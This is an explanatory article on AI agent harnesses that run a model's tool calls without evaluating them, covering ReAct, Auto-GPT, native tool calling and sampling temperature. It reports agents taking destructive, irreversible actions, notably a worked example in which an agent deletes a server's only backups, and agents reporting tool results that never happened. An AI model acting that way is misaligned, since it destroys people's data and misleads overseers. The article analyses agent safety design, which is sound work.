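# Agent loops that run a language model's proposed actions without evaluating them

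## What an agent loop is

An AI agent, as software developers have used the term since about 2023, is a language model joined to an ordinary computer program that carries out the actions the model proposes. In a cycle called the agent loop, the program sends the model some text, reads the reply, runs any command it contains, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. People use agent loops to write software, run servers and answer customers. The simplest loops run every proposed action that the program can parse, with no step in between to evaluate the action's downsides or risks.

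### Language models, tools and harnesses

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In *How coding agents work*, Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which the model receives as a list of six integers. The model generates text by drawing one token according to its probabilities, appending it to the text so far, and repeating.

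*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) points out two consequences of this that matter for agents. The same input can produce different outputs, because the tokens come from random draws. The model also keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, because its parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed during use. Its only record of the conversation is the context, meaning all the text it receives when it writes its next reply. The surrounding program therefore has to store the conversation and send all of it again for each reply.

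A tool is a function that the model can ask to run, such as a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), a web request or a payment. Developers give the model a written description of each tool and a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. Some agents need very few tools. Zechner's *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent* (2025) describes his agent, pi, which has four tools by default, for reading files, writing files, editing files and running any shell command.

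The program around the model is called the harness. It assembles the context, reads the model's reply, runs the tools and adds each result, called an observation, to the context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) equates an agent with a language model plus a harness.

The model only writes text, even when people say that "the AI deleted the file". According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own" but emits a structured request, and other code performs the operation. A reply containing a command to erase a disk is harmless until some program passes that command to the operating system. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, concludes that a harness should treat the model's reply as "a request, not a decision".

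The separation can also fail in the other direction, when the text reports an action that never happened. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen older models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, up to 42.5% of the runs ended with the agent reporting tool results when no tool had run. Much of this happened because the harness accepted the final answer and dropped the tool call whenever a model wrote both in the same reply.

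Gunsilius and colleagues note that most people now use "agent" only for systems in which the model picks the actions and their order. A program can therefore combine a model with tools without being an agent in this sense. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of simulated bank service, includes both kinds of system. In its pipeline, the bank's software ran every relevant lookup in advance and the model returned one list of actions. In its tool loop, the model called one tool, received the result and chose the next, for up to twenty steps.

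### The loop in pseudocode

Stripped of error recovery and display, the harness comes to about ten lines:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + user's request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    context = context + reply
    if reply contains no tool call: return reply
    call = parse(reply)
    if well_formed(call):
        observation = run(call)
    else:
        observation = error message
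    context = context + observation
```

Only `run(call)` touches anything outside the program, while every other line moves text around. The prompting method ReAct and the program Auto-GPT popularized this design, which has changed little since. Anthropic's guide tells developers to write essentially this loop, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

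The loop ends when the model writes a reply with no tool call in it. Many harnesses also cap its length. Joshi's harness stops after about 100 steps, and Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, lets the developer limit the number of passes or tokens. Zechner left such a cap out of pi because he had never found a use for one. These caps limit how long a run lasts, but they don't affect which command runs first, and one command can be enough to do damage.

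### Freeing disk space in three passes

Suppose a company connects an agent to a Linux server and asks it to free some disk space. One pass of the loop is one call to the model plus the tool run that follows it.

On the first pass the context holds the instructions, a description of the single tool and the request:

```
You maintain a Linux server.
Tool: shell(command) runs a command and returns its output.
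Request: The disk is nearly full. Please free some space.
```

The model writes a tool call, which asks how full the disk is and how large a few likely folders are:

```
shell("df -h /; du -sh /var/cache/apt /srv/*")
```

The harness finds the call in the reply, runs the command and appends the output. On the second pass the model receives everything above again, followed by this observation:

```
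Filesystem   Size  Used  Avail  Use%  Mounted on
/dev/sda1    100G   96G   4.0G   96%  /
2.1G   /var/cache/apt
17G    /srv/app
38G    /srv/backups-old
```

Several continuations are now plausible, and three of them will do for the purposes of the example.

| Proposed action | Command | Space freed | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the largest files | `du -ah / \| sort -rh \| head -20` | None | Nothing to undo |
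| Clear the package cache | `apt-get clean` | About 2 GB | Download the packages again |
| Delete the old backups folder | `rm -rf /srv/backups-old` | 38 GB | None, unless another copy exists |

Each of these has some probability under the model, and the draw settles which one appears. Say that in this run the model writes:

```
shell("rm -rf /srv/backups-old")
```

Nothing in the context shows whether the folder holds the only copy of anything, though the word "old" in its name is a hint. The harness runs the command anyway because the call is well formed.

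On the third pass the context has grown by the call and its result. The `rm` command prints nothing when it succeeds, so a careful harness inserts a placeholder (Joshi's checklist requires that results never be empty):

```
(no output)
```

The model then writes a closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends:

```
I removed /srv/backups-old, which freed about 38 GB.
```

The observation would have been the same two words whether the folder held rubbish or the company's last good backup. Feedback inside the loop catches failed commands quite well, because the loop returns an error message and the model can try something else. But a harmful command that succeeds produces no error, and any sign of the harm appears after the files have been deleted.

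Many models also write reasoning, which is text they produce for themselves before a reply or tool call. Here it would come before the `rm` line and might mention the risk of losing a backup. The harness in the pseudocode does nothing with this text and runs any tool call it finds.

### Checking the form of an action and judging its merit

A plain harness checks whether the reply parses, whether the named tool exists and whether the arguments have the right type before it acts. Strands Agents validates each request against the tool's schema, looks the tool up in a registry, runs it and returns any error to the model. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), which describes add-on components for agents, lists more of these faults, including unknown arguments and missing required ones. Simple fixed code can perform all of these checks because they concern only the form of the request.

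Schema checks exclude almost nothing for a tool as general as a shell. The schema Bolin prints for Codex's shell tool requires a command as a list, and accepts a working folder and a time limit. All three commands in the disk-space example would satisfy it. The schema for a narrower tool, such as one that can only clear the package cache, could exclude more, but the developer would then have done the judging in advance by deciding what the tool can do.

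Checking an action's form doesn't show whether the action is wise, what harm it could do or whether anyone can undo it. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a hypothetical case very close to the one above. A database agent finds a backup volume 95% full and assumes that a folder named "active" holds backups still in preparation, when it holds the live restore points. The agent's command to delete the folder's contents has correct syntax, matches the permitted patterns and runs under an account with sufficient rights, but it destroys the database's only restore points.

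The misreading is plausible. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, attributes 31 of its cases (35.6%) to requests that prioritize a tidy end state, with phrases like "clean up" or "optimize storage". Agents responded by deleting originals or overwriting source files. The researchers were looking for harmless-sounding inputs that lead to harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Given these cases, though, a request to free disk space seems like a fair test case.

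Deletion is the most vivid example. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives another, an email call that passes every type check although its body contains customer data from a different task. Gurram measured the effect of one such error. His software intercepted the first tool call of a run and replaced one argument with a wrong value of the right type, such as Manchester instead of London. Over 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and failed about half the tasks even without the substitution, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents' error rates. The mechanism does not depend on the models' age, because a type check cannot distinguish one city from another.

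Some systems use constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the required format, so the output always parses, but a call that parses can still be wrong. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constrained decoding raised the share of validly formatted calls from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. It did not change correctness for Llama and Mistral models that already wrote valid calls every time.

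An evaluation is a step that judges what a proposed action would do and can change whether it runs. A log that records the `rm` command for later inspection is not an evaluation, because it cannot stop the command. Neither is a schema check, which can stop a call but doesn't assess what the call would do. In the pseudocode, an evaluation would be one more condition just before `run(call)`. *The Harness Is the Model* includes a version of its tool loop with this addition. A second call to the same model receives the bank's manual and the conversation, and approves or blocks each message to a customer and each call that would change something. The harness does not run a blocked call, and the agent gets the reason back as text.

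### Why people build loops without evaluation

The most obvious reason to omit evaluation is simplicity. Willison estimates that a basic tool loop takes a few dozen lines of code on top of a model provider's interface. Evaluation needs a good deal more, including a rule for what to block and a plan for what happens next. Another reason is a design principle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns all reasoning to the model and all execution to the harness, which "does not second-guess model outputs". The guide does have the harness enforce a sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, but within those limits the model's proposal is final. Joshi warns against this when he places the model outside the trusted parts of the system.

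Speed is another reason to run actions without evaluating them. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request. Bolin and Yu's remedy, a panel of reviewing models, added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds per decision, depending on the level of risk. If each of 300 calls waited that long, the run would take 7 to 21 minutes longer. Reviewing only the risky calls would cut the delay, but the system would first have to identify them.

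A person takes even longer to evaluate an action, and may not be there. Many coding agents can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse one proposed action. When a scheduled run starts at night, nobody answers the prompt, and the agent either stops or goes ahead without permission. People who want long unattended runs therefore have a strong motive to turn the prompts off.

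Zechner goes further and argues that the checks are hardly worth having. His agent runs any command with the user's full privileges, without permission prompts or a second model reviewing the commands. He calls the safeguards in other coding agents "mostly security theater" because, he argues, an agent that can write code, run it and reach the network can get round them, and everybody switches them off to get work done. This argument has some force against checks meant to stop an attacker from stealing data by planting instructions in a file, but it is much weaker against checks meant to catch ordinary mistakes. In the disk-space example, nobody is trying to hide the `rm` command from a reviewer, so even a crude check for another copy of the folder might catch the mistake. Zechner advises anyone uneasy about full access to run the agent inside a container, an isolated environment with its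 own files. That protects the rest of the machine, but it does not help when the job is to clean up the server's own disk, because the agent then needs access to the files it might wrongly delete.

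## How agent frameworks turn model text into executed commands

The loop without an evaluation step comes from research where the agent had no harmful actions to choose from. In 2023 developers connected it to real files and shells, and model providers have since built most of it into their own interfaces. Between ReAct in 2022 and the tool calling of 2026, developers made many changes to how the harness finds a command in the model's reply, but fewer to what it checks before running the command.

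### ReAct

Before *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), researchers mostly studied language models' step-by-step reasoning in text and their choice of actions separately. *ReAct* combines the two in one loop. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which contains every observation and action so far. The language model supplies a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives each possible next action aₜ a probability in that context, and the agent picks its next action according to this policy.

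In ReAct, Yao and colleagues then expanded the agent's set of actions from A, the actions the environment accepts, to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. They call a choice from L a thought. A thought only adds text to the context used for the next choice. It does not affect the environment or produce an observation.

For question answering, the model could search Wikipedia for a page, look up a word on that page, or finish with an answer. The prompt held up to six worked examples that people had written, and the model continued in the same format. An invented run in that format looks like this:

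```
Question: What is the birthplace of the architect of the Sydney Opera House?
Thought 1: I need to find out who designed the building.
Action 1: Search[Sydney Opera House]
Observation 1: The Sydney Opera House is an arts centre by Jørn Utzon.
Thought 2: The architect is Jørn Utzon, so I need his birthplace.
Action 2: Search[Jørn Utzon]
Observation 2: Jørn Utzon was a Danish architect from Copenhagen.
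Thought 3: The answer is Copenhagen.
Action 3: Finish[Copenhagen]
```

The model writes the thoughts and actions, and the harness writes the observations. The code in *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) separates them with a stop string. It prompts the model to continue from "Thought 1:" and ends the generation when the model reaches "Observation 1:". Without that stop, the model would probably invent the observation too, since an observation comes next in every example.

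The code then splits the text at "Action 1:" and compares the start of the action with the names of the known commands. If nothing matches, it returns "Invalid action" as the observation. The code makes no other check before running the action. The version for a household game is even cruder. It passes every line to the game, including thoughts, and then replaces the game's response to a thought with "OK."

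Yao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so the model always took the most probable next token. They suspected that this caused a common failure in which the agent kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They labelled a sample of failed question-answering runs by hand and classed 47% as reasoning errors, a category that includes these repetitions. The released code limits such loops by stopping the agent after 7 steps on questions and 49 in the household game.

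They got their main results by running PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, in two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does chores such as finding a spray bottle and putting it somewhere else. WebShop is a mock online store with 1.18 million products, where the agent must choose an item that meets a customer's description.

| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
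|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| Same model and examples, without thoughts | 45% | 30.1% |
| Imitation learning | 37% | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | Not tested | 28.7% |

The ALFWorld column shows each method's best result from several trials. ReAct solved 57% of the games on average across six prompts, and 48% with the worst prompt. On WebShop, human experts succeeded 59.6% of the time. On one of the two question-answering benchmarks, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for step-by-step reasoning without actions.

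These results were good evidence for the format in 2022, but the reason for the gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, hurt performance. If that is right, a sensible thought printed above an action is weak evidence that the thought led to the action.

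People could intervene by editing the agent's thoughts. In one household task the agent was failing, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then completed the task. But someone has to read the thoughts while the agent is running.

Yao and colleagues limited harm through their choice of environments. In their ethics statement, they mention the danger of connecting a model to the outside world and explain that their agent could not really buy anything on WebShop or edit Wikipedia. The worst a bad proposal could cause was a failed game. A developer who keeps the loop but replaces those environments with a shell loses that protection, and the loop has no other safeguard.

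### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The user gave the agent a name, a role and a list of goals, and the program called OpenAI's GPT models in a loop to pursue those goals. A Japanese walkthrough of the source code, *[2023年4月版]Auto-GPTのコードを解き明かす。驚異のAIハック!~その2* (2023), reproduces the prompt and the main functions as they were that April.

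The prompt begins with the agent's name and role, followed by an instruction to decide everything "independently without seeking user assistance". A list of constraints follows the goals and includes a warning that short-term memory holds about 4,000 words. The commands come next, ranging from a Google search to deleting a file or running a shell command, followed by a short list of resources, such as internet access. The "Performance evaluation" section contains instructions for the model to review its actions, criticize its own behavior and learn from past decisions, and its last line begins "Every command has a cost".

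The prompt ends with a reply format in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. In the disk-space example from the previous section, a reply in this format might look like this:

```
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "The old backups take up 38 GB.",
    "reasoning": "Removing them frees more space than anything else.",
    "plan": "- delete the folder\n- report the result",
    "criticism": "I have not checked whether another copy exists.",
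    "speak": "I am going to remove the old backups."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "execute_shell",
    "args": {"command_line": "rm -rf /srv/backups-old"}
  }
}
```

This reply is invented, and a user would first have had to switch shell commands on. It shows how little depends on most of the fields:

| Field | What the prompt asks for | What the code does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `text` | The current thought | Prints it |
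| `reasoning` | The reasons behind it | Prints it |
| `plan` | A bulleted long-term plan | Prints it line by line |
| `criticism` | Constructive self-criticism | Prints it |
| `speak` | A summary for the user | Reads it aloud if speech is on |
| `command` | A command name and arguments | Runs the matching function |

The function that extracts the next action, `get_command`, reads only the `command` field. No branch in the path to execution depends on the criticism, so the `rm` command above would run even though the same reply contains an objection to it. The harness stores the whole reply in the agent's memory, so the criticism can influence what the model writes on a later pass, but by then the folder would already be deleted.

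The criticism that models wrote in this field was often irrelevant. *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports GPT-4's replies when the poster ran the prompt by hand with the goal of writing a short story about flowers. The plan in the first reply ended with tweeting the story to the user, which nobody had requested. The criticism in that reply dealt with plagiarism and clichés, and didn't mention that a tweet is public. The poster doubted that the criticism field was needed, though removing the reasoning field caused problems.

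No code implements the line about cost either. The reply format has no field for a cost or a risk, and none of the functions between parsing and execution computes one. In the prompt, cost means the number of commands, since the instruction that follows is to use as few steps as possible. Deleting the backups folder takes one command and looking for another copy first brings the total to two, so the instruction, read literally, is a reason to skip the check.

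#### Whether the thoughts came first

A language model writes from left to right, so a criticism can change the command's probability only if it comes before the command. The April 2023 code contains two versions of the format. The prompt puts the thoughts first, as do the replies in the forum post, but a constant called `JSON_SCHEMA` puts the command first.

The walkthrough's code settles the conflict by showing that, in normal operation, the model wrote its criticism before its command. The harness uses the constant only to repair replies that it cannot parse. It first tries mechanical fixes, such as discarding any text before the first brace and after the last one. If those fail, it sends the broken reply and the schema to a model and tells it to act as a Python function that repairs JSON. By then the first model has already written its command, so the order in the schema did not affect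 its choice.

The repair function is described as "brilliant at guessing when the format is incorrect", and the harness treats the repaired reply like any other. The second model could alter a file name while fixing a bracket, and the harness would check only whether the result parses.

The program originally passed no value for temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, so GPT-3.5 used its default of 1. *Feature/add ability change temperature* (waynehamadi, 2023), a code change that the project accepted on 13 April, made temperature a setting. The contributor kept the default at 1 but strongly recommended 0, partly because it had produced far fewer JSON errors. The project later changed the default to 0.

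#### Approval and continuous mode

In its normal mode, Auto-GPT had a person evaluate the model's proposed commands. The program displayed each command with its arguments and waited for the user's response. The user could type `y` to run it, `n` to quit, or a comment, which the program sent to the model in place of the command's result. Typing `y -5` authorized five commands in a row, including some the model had not yet written.

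AutoGPT's continuous mode runs commands without asking the user to approve them, and nothing else evaluates them in the user's place. The user guide still documents the mode, but the maintainers call it "potentially dangerous" and don't recommend it, because the agent may run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". A separate option limits the number of passes through the loop.

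AutoGPT's settings provided some protection. According to its *Options* page, the agent can by default read and write files only inside its own workspace folder, and the user can disable commands by name. In the April 2023 code, a request to run a shell command without the required setting returned a refusal that included an instruction not to attempt to bypass the restriction. These settings exclude whole kinds of action in advance but don't evaluate individual actions, so inside the workspace `delete_file` worked the same way on a scratch file as on a week of results.

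### Native tool calling

Since then, model providers have trained their models to write tool calls in a fixed format and to return them separately from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop as the pseudocode in the previous section, except that the call arrives as a separate entry, so the program doesn't have to search the reply for braces. The entry contains a function name, arguments in JSON and an identifier that links the result to the call. Anthropic advises developers to use a tool call for any decision they would otherwise extract from a reply with a text pattern.

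Tool calling still works through text. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the context in a syntax its models have seen in training, and bills them as input tokens. Anthropic publishes schemas for common tools such as the shell and the text editor, and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs using those exact schemas. The models call these tools more reliably than custom equivalents and recover better from errors. But this training took place before the agent connected to any particular server, so it gives the model no information about whether `/srv/backups-old` on that server holds the last copy of the data.

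#### Stricter schemas and narrower tools

Auto-GPT's harness detected a malformed reply after the model had written it. OpenAI's strict mode instead makes the arguments conform to the schema as the model generates them, and OpenAI recommends always turning it on. To use it, the developer has to mark every field as required and forbid additional ones. Like the constrained decoding described earlier, strict mode guarantees the form of the call.

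OpenAI advises developers to design tool arguments that rule out invalid combinations, and not to ask the model for information the program already has. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, for example, the refund tool should take no order number, because the code can fill it in. The model then cannot refund the wrong order, though it can still issue a refund that the customer should not get.

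The sample code in these guides runs each call immediately. In OpenAI's example, the program checks whether the requested function is `get_horoscope`, reads the star sign from the arguments and calls the function. This is reasonable for generating a horoscope, but a second sample sends email the same way, and OpenAI lists issuing refunds among the things a tool could do. If a developer copies the pattern for those tools, the agent will send any email the model writes and issue any refund it requests.

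Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* describes a helper that saves developers from writing the agent loop themselves and runs tools whenever the model calls them. It advises developers who want human approval or conditional execution to write the loop by hand, so leaving evaluation out takes less work than including it.

The Agent SDK is a library that runs the same loop as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes hooks, developer-written code that can change or block a call before it runs. In the default permission mode, a call to a tool that no rule allows needs approval from a function the developer supplies. Without that function, the library blocks the call. The model receives the refusal as an observation and usually tries something else. This default is safer than continuous mode, which ran every call without approval, but the approval function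 checks for possible harm only if the developer writes it to do so.

Developers can't check some tool calls before they run. Anthropic runs web searches and its code sandbox on its own servers, and these calls have usually finished by the time the response reaches the developer's program. This is fairly safe because these tools don't directly touch the customer's files or accounts.

#### Several calls in one reply

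ReAct and Auto-GPT ran one action per pass, so the model saw each result before it chose the next action. Current models can put several calls into a single reply, and OpenAI tells developers to assume that they will. This saves time when an agent needs to read five files, but the model writes the later calls before it has seen any result from the earlier ones.

Suppose the disk-space agent writes two calls in one reply, the first to list the backups folder and the second to delete it. The listing might show that the folder contains the only backup from last night. The harness would receive that output before running the deletion, but the model would not see it until both calls had finished. To prevent conflicts between calls, the Agent SDK runs read-only tools at the same time and tools that change something one after another, but the model still cannot reconsider between calls.

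Developers can turn off parallel tool calls. OpenAI has a setting for this called `parallel_tool_calls`, and the sample code in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* includes an equivalent. Making one call at a time seems worth the delay when an agent can delete things.

OpenAI also lets a model write a small JavaScript program that calls tools. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* gives sample instructions that keep actions with side effects out of the program and require the agent to seek approval with a direct call before it changes any inventory. These rules are prompt text, like Auto-GPT's line about cost, but the developer's application still executes the functions that the program calls and could enforce the same rules in code.

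#### Reasoning kept between calls

In ReAct, the thoughts stayed in the context as ordinary text, and current systems preserve the model's reasoning too. OpenAI requires developers to return a response's reasoning items together with the tool results. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that this 2026 model always reasons before it replies and developers cannot turn this off. Developers have to send its reasoning blocks back unmodified, and the interface checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed.

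This helps the model keep track of a long task, but the harness can read less of the model's reasoning than Auto-GPT could. By default, the reasoning blocks from Opus 5.5 arrive with their text field empty. Short notes that the model writes between tool calls also arrive empty, so an application that used to show them to its users stops doing so unless the developer changes a setting. People also can't repair a run by editing a thought, as Yao and colleagues did in the household game. If the reasoning contained the sentence "I have not checked whether another copy exists", a harness with the default settings could not display it or act on it.

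Opus 5.5 also rejects any request that forces the model to call a tool. OpenAI still lets developers require a specific function, so a harness could require a call to a backup-checking tool at the start of every cleanup. A developer using Opus 5.5 has to ask for the call in the prompt or have the harness run the check itself, which is more dependable anyway.

#### Stop conditions and limits

Auto-GPT ended a run when the model issued a `task_complete` command or the user quit. With native tool calling, each response includes the reason the model stopped. Anthropic's loop continues while that reason is `tool_use` and ends if the model has finished its turn, reached the maximum length, produced a stop string chosen by the developer, or refused. When tools run on Anthropic's own servers, the loop pauses after a set number of passes, and the developer can resume it by sending the conversation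 back.

A refusal is the closest thing in the loop to a judgement about content. Opus 5.5 runs with safety classifiers, separate programs that look for requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When a request is declined, the loop ends and the refusal gives the policy area. The classifiers look for misuse, so an ordinary request to tidy a server does not trigger them.

The Agent SDK can limit the number of passes that use tools and the money spent. Neither limit is set by default, though Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in regular use. In an example from the documentation, an agent fixing failing tests runs the tests in the first pass, reads two files in the second, and edits one of them and reruns the tests in the third. A limit of two passes would have stopped it just before the edit.

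In these designs, the harness computes a cost only for the budget. It adds up what the developer pays for the model's work, including the work of any subagents (agents that the first one starts). Deleting a 38 GB folder takes a few dozen tokens, so by this measure it is one of the cheapest actions an agent can take.

### Checks before an action runs

The table compares the designs as their code or documentation presents them. A developer can add an evaluation to any of them, and the last column shows who or what judges an action if the developer doesn't add one.

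| Design | What the harness checks first | Who judges the action |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, question answering | The action starts with a known command name | Nobody |
| Auto-GPT, normal mode | The reply parses, and the settings permit the command | The user |
| Auto-GPT, continuous mode | The same | Nobody |
| OpenAI's sample loop | The function name, plus the schema in strict mode | Nobody |
| Anthropic's tool runner | The types of the arguments | Nobody |
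| Claude Agent SDK, default mode | Allow and deny rules | The developer's approval function, for tools without a rule |

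## How temperature decides which action is drawn

In the disk-space example, a random draw determined whether the agent listed files, cleared the package cache or deleted the old backups. Temperature controls how strongly this draw favors the most likely option. Developers often lower it to make an agent more dependable, as Auto-GPT's developers did in 2023. A lower temperature makes an agent's choices more consistent, but it can't change which option has the highest score.

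### From scores to probabilities

For every token in its vocabulary, a language model computes a score, which researchers call a logit. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the score of option i, T is the temperature, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the options. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) compares the result to a Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use to describe how particles spread over energy levels at a given temperature.

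The formula applies to tokens, but whole commands make an easier first example. Suppose deleting the backups has a score of 2, clearing the cache 1 and listing the files 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives the probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation, widening the gaps between them.

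| Temperature | Delete the backups | Clear the cache | List the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.) The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so at that setting software always takes the option with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

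The ratio between any two probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), so the option with the higher score is more likely at every temperature above 0. No temperature setting makes deletion less likely than clearing the cache. A very high temperature can only bring the probability of each of the three commands close to one third, which makes the agent act almost at random.

Suppose the company runs this agent on 1,000 servers with identical contexts. At temperature 1 it deletes about 665 backup folders, and at temperature 0 it deletes all 1,000. If the scores were swapped, with listing at 2 and deletion at 0, the agent would delete about 90 folders at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0. A low temperature makes the choice repeatable in both cases, but it makes the agent safer only in the second. A developer can't tell from the formula which case applies, or whether probable actions tend to be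 good ones.

Repeatability has some value for testing. With a 9% chance of deletion, ten test runs would all avoid it 39% of the time, and the developer might conclude that the agent is fine. At temperature 0, a single test would show whether the agent chooses deletion in that context. The result wouldn't carry over to a server with different folders, because the model would compute new scores there.

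Two related settings remove unlikely options before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Developers use these settings to exclude nonsense, but both filter only by probability. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 would keep deletion and cache clearing, whose probabilities total 0.91, and drop the listing command, the only one of the three that changes nothing on the server.

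### Greedy decoding and the most probable command

A real command consists of several tokens, and the model draws them one at a time. The probability of the whole command is the probability of its first token, times that of the second token given the first, and so on. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable command.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities to five commands, and that the first word of each is a single token:

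| Command | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -l /srv/backups-old` | 0.3 | Lists the folder |
| `rm -r /srv/backups-old` | 0.2 | Deletes it |
| `rm -rf /srv/backups-old` | 0.2 | Deletes it |
| `find /srv/backups-old -delete` | 0.2 | Deletes it |
| `du -sh /srv/backups-old` | 0.1 | Measures it |

The most likely command is `ls`. But two commands begin with `rm`, so `rm` has a probability of 0.4 as the first token, compared with 0.3 for `ls`. Greedy decoding therefore picks `rm` first and produces a complete deletion command with a probability of only 0.2.

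"The most probable action" can therefore mean either the most probable command or the most probable effect. `ls` is the most probable command, but at temperature 1 the agent deletes the folder in 60% of draws, because three different commands delete it. A list of the model's most probable commands would start with the harmless `ls`, even though the agent is more likely to delete the folder.

Lowering the temperature without reaching 0 has a similar effect. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 is the same as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1. When real software does this to the first token, the probability of `rm` rises from 0.40 to 0.53 and that of `ls` stays at 0.30. If software could apply the temperature to whole commands instead, the probability of `ls` would rise.

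| Outcome | Temperature 1 | 0.5 on each token | 0.5 on whole commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the folder | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Delete it, by any command | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Measure it | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the first method becomes certain to choose deletion, while the second becomes certain to choose listing. Software uses the first method because there are far too many possible commands to score them all. Search methods that keep several partial strings at once can get closer to the most likely command but need more computation.

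When the model reasons before acting, the draw that decides the action may come long before the command. If the model has just written "I should look inside first", it will almost certainly write `ls` next, and if it has written "these are old, so I can remove them", it will almost certainly write a deletion command. In both cases, the probabilities of the command's own tokens would be close to 1. The choice would look confident to a harness that checked only those probabilities, even if a nearly even draw two hundred tokens earlier had settled it.

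### Why temperature 0 can still give different output

With greedy decoding, the same context should always produce the same reply, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it gets 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A language model's scores come from very long sums, so a different order of addition gives slightly different scores.

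He argues that identical requests can get different outputs because the batch size, the number of requests a server handles together, varies. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no user can see or control. Engineers often blame the graphics chip's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this is mostly wrong for language models. When he repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical to the last bit.

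He tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. He sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs produced the same first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". When he switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

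The fix slows the server down. On a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of He's two versions. He had put little work into optimizing them, so further work could probably reduce the slowdown.

Rounding differences are tiny, so they change a greedy choice only if the top two tokens have nearly equal scores. They would never reverse the scores of 2 and 1 in the disk-space example. But a long agent run involves choosing many thousands of tokens, and some of those choices will be close. After one token differs, every later token depends on a different context, so a change of wording on the first pass can lead to a different command on the fifth.

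Even perfectly repeatable software would not make an agent repeat itself on a live server, because the context differs from run to run. For example, the output of `df` changes as the disk fills up, and log files contain the time. A working server has no fixed limit on the number of different contexts, whereas the experiment in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), in which models chose their own learning goals, had only ten possible configurations. The paper attributes all the variation at temperature 0 to those ten different inputs.

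### Repetition at low temperature

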